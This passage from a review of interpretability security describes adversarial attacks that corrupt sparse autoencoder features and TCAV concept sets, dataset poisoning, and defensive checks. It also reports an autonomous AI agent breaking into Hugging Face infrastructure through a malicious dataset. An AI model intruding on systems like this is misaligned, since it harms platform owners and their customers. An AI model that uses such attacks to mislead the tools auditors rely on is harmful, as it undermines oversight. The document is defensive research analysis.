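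The experiments used the language models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B with published autoencoders. For each dataset and model, Li and colleagues selected 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a harmful instruction and a harmless one. They added a short prompt asking what the sentence was about and read the features at the end of the prompt. They compared two texts by calculating the share of most active features that the texts had in common.

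With Gemma2-9B, a dictionary of about 131,000 features and the harmful instructions, one token was enough to have these effects:

- An untargeted attack left only about 20–30% of the original features among the most active ones.
- A targeted attack nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text.
- An attack on a single feature could switch more than 60% of the selected features on or off, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off.

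Attempts to activate the features with the lowest activation were the exception and consistently failed. Many of these features are probably dead, meaning that no input can activate them. The attacks also switched off features that have clear and consistent names in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue.

The texts had between 5 and 30 tokens, so changing one token alters a fifth of a five-token headline. A different word can also change the meaning, and some features should then change. Li and colleagues addressed this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect one broad concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from the model's activations. After the attack, the share of texts in which the probes missed the concept rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The model therefore still represented the general topic, although a probe for harmfulness would not detect smaller changes in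 meaning.

There is less evidence that the model's output stayed the same. The researchers informally checked examples of the model's summaries of the original and altered texts. The added words rarely appeared in the summaries, though some summaries did differ.

Some of this fragility appears even without an adversary. When Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original features fell to between 66% and 73%. For the Gemma2-9B model described above, it fell to 69%, compared with 20–30% after the attack. Synonyms alone account for nearly half of that fall. They did not switch any of the individually selected features on or off, so an auditor who relies on one named feature has more reason to worry about deliberate attacks than about changes of wording.

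The untargeted attack became more effective in deeper layers, while the targeted attack became less effective. Perturbations made using one language model also worked on others, though less well. An adversary without access to the victim's model could therefore use a surrogate model to disrupt the overall list of features. Switching a particular feature this way would be harder, since the features of different models do not correspond.

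These results are compatible with evidence that an autoencoder can make the model itself harder to attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts the autoencoder into a language model, so that later layers receive the reconstruction ĥ. Attack texts prepared on the original model succeeded only 0.5% of the time with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% of the time with 128 or 256. A sparser reconstruction seems to discard details that the attack depends on. Even when attacks on the model's behaviour fail to transfer, the autoencoder's feature list can still be easy to change.

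### Supplied, trained-in and discovered concepts

TCAV, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders differ in where the concept comes from, and this determines how long tampering lasts.

| | TCAV | Concept bottleneck model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the concept | the user, through example data | people who choose and label concepts for training | the autoencoder finds a feature and people name it |
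| When it becomes fixed | when the user fits the CAV | when developers train the model | when developers train the autoencoder; the name can change later |
| Effect of altering one explained input | at most one image's share of the TCAV score | concepts for that input, and possibly its class | features for that input |
| Effect of altering the concept data | all explanations that use the examples | explanations and predictions of the model | all explanations that use the dictionary or its names |
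| Repair after tampering with concept data | replace the examples and refit the CAV | correct the labels and retrain the model | replace the dictionary or correct the names |

Tampering with concept data has a longer-lasting effect than altering a single input. Concept bottleneck models are the hardest to repair, because correcting the labels does not fix a model already trained on the wrong ones. With TCAV, users can refit the CAV from clean images without changing the model. They can also retrain a sparse autoencoder without changing the model if they use it only to read activations. If they insert it into the model, a faulty dictionary can change predictions too.

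To make a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, developers start from a trained network, build concept scores from directions similar to CAVs and train a new class predictor on those scores. They need only example images for each concept, as in TCAV, but the scores determine the class, as in any bottleneck model. An adversary who used token pushing on the example images could therefore change predictions as well as explanations. To repair the model, the developers would have to replace the images and then rebuild it.

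It is also harder to say what the correct concept would have been for a sparse autoencoder. *SALVE* (2025), which presents a method for editing networks through autoencoder features, trained ten autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. Each learned a different set of features. A user who suspects tampering therefore can't train a second autoencoder and compare the features one by one, because untampered ones differ too. Comparing the effects of suppressing features may work better. When *SALVE* suppressed features for each class, the loss of accuracy was nearly identical across all ten autoencoders.

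## Why shared concept data creates shared risk

A few dozen images are enough to define a concept for TCAV, and a published set saves other people from collecting their own. Brown and Kvinge call these small sets of positive examples a "single point of failure". People often keep them in one place and reuse them many times, so anyone who alters one set can mislead users who work with different models and ask about different classes.

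### From one set of images to many explanations

Suppose an adversary replaces the 40 striped images in a public collection with versions altered by token pushing. Everyone who downloads the images uses them to fit CAVs in their own model, then uses each CAV for every class they want to explain. If ten teams each examine 20 classes at five layers, they fit 50 CAVs and calculate 1,000 scores from the same altered images. By contrast, perturbing one explained photograph usually changes only that photograph's explanation, and altering one class image in TCAV has a limited effect on the score. A tampered pool of random images could spread as widely as altered positive examples if many users drew their negative examples from it.

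Users share networks and code as well as concept images. Brown and Kvinge, for example, took trained networks from one public library, Torchvision, and their TCAV code from another, Captum. Someone who altered either library could also mislead many people. But a manipulated network affects only its users, while the same striped images can be used with any image model. Users also routinely measure a network's accuracy, but they have no equally simple test for a folder of pictures.

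After the publisher restores the original images, users who downloaded the altered ones still have them, along with the CAVs fitted to them and any results based on those CAVs. Users who downloaded the collection before the images were altered have clean copies. Two teams that name the same collection may therefore have used different images, and they can find this out only if they recorded a version or kept the files.

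### Transfer between layers

An altered set can mislead many users only if it works at layers and in models that the adversary did not target. Brown and Kvinge tested this across layers by attacking the striped images at one layer of InceptionV1 and running TCAV at another. The table gives the magnitude scores for stripes in the class "zebra".

| Layer attacked | TCAV at mixed3a | TCAV at mixed3b | TCAV at mixed4a | TCAV at mixed4b |
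|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| mixed3a | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| mixed3b | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| mixed4a | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| mixed4b | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| mixed4c | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| mixed4d | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

When the adversary attacked the layer that TCAV used, the score averaged about 0.36. In the other 20 combinations it averaged about 0.29. The table shows that the adversary lost nothing by not knowing which layer the user would choose. But many of these scores have margins of error of 0.05 to 0.11, so we can't conclude that attacking a different layer works better.

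A later layer receives the image only through the earlier ones, so the adversary can't change the activations at mixed4b without also changing those at mixed3a. This explains why the activations change at every layer, but not why they change in a direction that matters for zebras.

### Transfer to other models and methods

Brown and Kvinge also used the striped images they had altered using InceptionV1 to explain MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, and a Vision Transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. They ran TCAV at three layers of MobileNetV2 and at blocks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of the transformer. The score for stripes in the class "zebra" fell significantly at every layer and block tested except the transformer's block 4.

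The adversary needed no information about either network, so someone could prepare an attack on a public model and use it to mislead people whose models they have never seen. Brown and Kvinge describe the transfer between architectures as moderate. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, which may have led them to represent stripes similarly. A network trained on medical scans or satellite pictures would be a harder test of transfer.

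Brown and Kvinge do not report a comparison with Gaussian noise for MobileNetV2 or the transformer. Noise alone lowered the score considerably at one layer of InceptionV1, so part of the fall in the other two networks could also come from a general sensitivity to disturbed images. If so, users would still be misled, but a publisher's careless image processing could do some of the same damage as an adversary.

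The same altered images also spoiled faceted feature visualizations, although noise did almost as much damage. The altered CAV seems to have steered the pictures in a different direction instead of ceasing to steer them. If the attack had only removed the concept, the pictures should have looked like plain feature visualizations, which use no concept. But their distance from the plain ones was 0.94, compared with 1.08 and 0.96 for the two clean runs.

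Switching to another way of computing CAVs may not protect users from an altered concept set. *Concept activation vectors* gives conditions under which PatternCAV, FastCAV and ridge regression are equivalent, and under those conditions an altered set that misleads users of one method misleads users of all three.

The experiments on other architectures covered one concept and one class, and the attack only had to make stripes look less important. An attack that makes an irrelevant concept look important is probably harder to transfer, because the altered images have to move towards a particular concept in a network that the adversary has not seen. Brown and Kvinge did not test whether corgi pictures altered on InceptionV1 would also make corgis look important for honeycombs in the transformer. They also did not test the attack on a real shared repository, where a hosting service might resize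 or compress the images before anyone downloads them.

### Why replication may not help

Having another team repeat an analysis normally guards against error, but how well it does so depends on what the teams share. Suppose each concept set has a 5% chance of having been altered, a figure invented for this example because the true rate is unknown. The table compares three teams that share one set with three teams that each use an independent set.

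| Outcome | One shared set | Three independent sets |
|---|---|---|
| All three teams exposed | 5% | 0.0125% |
| At least two teams exposed | 5% | 0.725% |
| At least one team exposed | 5% | 14.3% |
| Average number of teams exposed | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The 0.0125% figure is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05. Independent sets don't reduce the average number of exposed teams, and they make it more likely that at least one team is exposed. Their advantage is that the teams will probably get different results when something is wrong. If one team gets a TCAV score of 0.2 and the others get 0.8, they have a reason to look at the images. Teams that share an altered set may all get 0.2 and take their agreement as confirmation.

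A small shared risk removes most of this advantage. Suppose the three teams collect their images separately but from the same website, and there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with the whole site. If each team's total risk is still 5%, the chance that all three are exposed is about 1%, or 80 times the chance for fully independent sets.

Repeating the runs with new negative examples doesn't help, because the positive examples stay the same. An analyst who tries another layer, another kind of CAV or another network may still be using the same altered pictures. The transfer results show that an altered set can produce agreement between different networks, which would usually be good evidence. An exception such as block 4 might be the only warning, and an analyst could easily attribute it to a peculiarity of that block.

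Sharing also has advantages, because it lets people compare results and a publisher may protect one collection better than many small teams protect their own. Suppose three teams could either share a well-guarded set with a 0.5% chance of alteration or keep private sets that each had an independent 5% chance. Sharing would reduce the average number of exposed teams from 0.15 to 0.015, but the chance that all three were exposed would be 0.5%, which is 40 times the chance with private sets. The better arrangement depends on whether occasional errors or errors shared by every team would do more harm.

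### How many people use the same data

Brown and Kvinge say that people often centralize positive examples of a concept, but they did not count how many people use any one set. Researchers do reuse benchmarks, and Brown and Kvinge, Sinha and colleagues, and Lai and colleagues all used Caltech-UCSD Birds. This is weak evidence that hospitals or banks share data, since they may collect images for their own concepts.

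Collections with different names can contain the same pictures. Broden, a large collection of images labelled with visual concepts, includes images from the Describable Textures Dataset, the source of Brown and Kvinge's striped images. Someone who switched from one to the other to check a result for "striped" might reuse many of the same photographs. Training datasets can overlap too. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from a larger collection, LAION-2B-en. A software library that included concept images would also give everyone who installed it the same set, even if their reports used different names for it.

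Published sparse autoencoder dictionaries create a narrower dependence, because each dictionary belongs to one layer of one model. An altered dictionary can't affect people who use other models, the way altered striped images can. But people who study the same language model may all use the same dictionary, because training another takes work and computing power. They may also take feature names from the same public catalogue, and someone who changed a name there could mislead them without changing the dictionary itself.

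### Whether someone could alter hosted data

Carlini and colleagues studied how an outsider could change training data that other people download. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users fetch the pictures from the original sites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and supply different pictures. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer and later users see different content at the same address.

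Researchers found that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests for images, without supplying any altered ones. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an adversary could have poisoned.

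This is strong evidence that people download data without checking them, but the numbers do not carry over directly to concept sets. Poisoning a training set may take only 0.01% of the images. In the toy example, an adversary had to move 27 of the 40 positive examples to reverse the CAV, or 9 if each could move much further. The lower number may be more relevant because the owner of a domain can supply any picture, but it is still 22.5% of the set.

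The oldest dataset in the study, PubFig, had 6.5% of its images on expired domains. At that rate, a set of 40 concept images would have two or three on expired domains, on average. An attacker who bought those domains would seldom control enough of the set, unless most of the images came from one site. A maintainer can also publish all 40 images as a single file, and split-view poisoning does not work on a file the maintainer stores. The more likely attacker is someone who can change that file or offers an altered copy elsewhere.

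A published version of a dataset can preserve a change that was quickly undone. Carlini and colleagues describe an adversary who edits a Wikipedia article just before the site's regular snapshot. Editors may undo the change within hours, but it remains in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that an adversary could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot if nothing else prevented it. Similarly, if someone alters a concept set shortly before its maintainer releases a new version, that version will permanently contain the alteration.

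An intruder could also tamper with concept data through the platform that hosts it. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets, using a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, although the company had not finished assessing the effect on customer data. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) later reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which appeared to concern cybersecurity challenges. Access alone does not show that the intruder altered any data, so the breach is not a known case of tampering with concept data.

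Brown and Kvinge mention no real case either. The closest evidence is a search by Carlini and colleagues for signs of split-view poisoning in two training datasets. They looked for domains that had changed owners and whose pictures had also changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), they found only one such domain with visibly different pictures, and it belonged to a domain reseller that was showing advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M. Because the search covered only training data and one method of tampering, it reveals little about small pixel changes to a concept set.

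### Checks on concept data

The usefulness of a check depends on whether the adversary altered the images before or after the publisher released them.

| Check | Alteration after publication | Alteration before publication | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | detects any change | misses it | the adversary also replaces the checksum |
| Signed version | detects any change, including in copies elsewhere | misses it | the publisher is dishonest or loses the signing key |
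| Retained originals | reveal the change and allow repair | reveal it if they are older than the alteration | the adversary can reach the originals too |
| Independently collected set | may reveal it | may reveal it | honest sets differ, or share a hidden source |
| Re-encoding | may weaken it | may weaken it | the adversary prepares for it |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file. With a cryptographic method such as SHA-256, changing even one pixel value gives a different code. Users can therefore detect token pushing that happened after publication by computing the code for the downloaded file and comparing it with the published one. If someone altered the images before the publisher computed the code, the two codes match and the check misses the alteration.

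Checksums also protect only people who check them. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, came with checksums, but Carlini and colleagues found that, for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download programs checked them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers of the datasets they had studied, six datasets added SHA-256 checksums for their images.

An exact check can reject many harmless images when they are hosted on other people's websites. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. If a 40-image concept set changed at the same rate, about 13 images would pass. A perceptual checksum, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them. But token pushing also makes small changes, so a perceptual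 checksum might accept the altered images. Carlini and colleagues also point out that adversaries can fool this kind of checksum.

A digital signature shows who issued a checksum. The publisher signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces both the images and their checksums on a website can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The signature confirms only where the files came from, so it is also valid for images that someone altered before the publisher signed the checksum.

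A dishonest publisher could also sign two versions and give the altered one only to selected users. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public record of what maintainers distribute, modelled on the logs that browsers use to check website certificates. Users could then see whether they had received the same files as everyone else. They also suggest delaying a release until moderators have reviewed recent changes. This would not stop token pushing because, as they note, review fails when changes affect only machines and look acceptable to people.

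Original images kept out of the adversary's reach can reveal an alteration made before publication. For example, a photographer might keep the files from her camera offline. Comparing them with the published images would show which pixels had changed, and users could refit their CAVs to the originals. Carlini and colleagues could search for poisoning more thoroughly in CC3M than in LAION-400M because they had the original CC3M images and could look for both exact and visible changes. For LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the originals, so they could measure only how similar the pictures were.

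A user can check a shared concept set against independently collected images without the publisher's cooperation. In the toy example, suppose the activations of striped images have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and a user photographs ten striped objects. If the 40 shared images are clean, the two sets' means will typically differ by about 0.35 in each coordinate. If an adversary has moved the activations of all the shared images by 3, the difference will be more than eight times as large, so ten photographs are enough to reveal the attack. If the adversary has moved only ten of the 40, the means will differ by about 0.75, which could happen by chance.

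As with negative examples, two unaltered sets can also differ because they show different things, so a disagreement isn't enough to tell which set is wrong, if either is. A third set can help if it comes from a different source than the other two. Taking new photographs is safer in this respect than using a search engine, which might return pictures from the altered collection.

Re-encoding means saving the images again, for example at a different size or with stronger compression. Token pushing relies on precise pixel changes, and compression might remove some of them. Re-encoding could therefore help even if the adversary altered the images before publication and the user has nothing to compare them with. Brown and Kvinge did not test this. Their results with noise suggest that re-encoding could also change the scores from clean images, so a user would have to measure its effect on images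 they trust.

An adversary who expects re-encoding can account for it when optimising the pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues' adversary did the same for a detector that smoothed images, and the detector then missed most of the attacks. Re-encoding also doesn't help when a picture shows the wrong thing, such as a dotted fabric in a folder of stripes. Users who also rely on a checksum have to verify it before re-encoding, because re-encoding changes the file.
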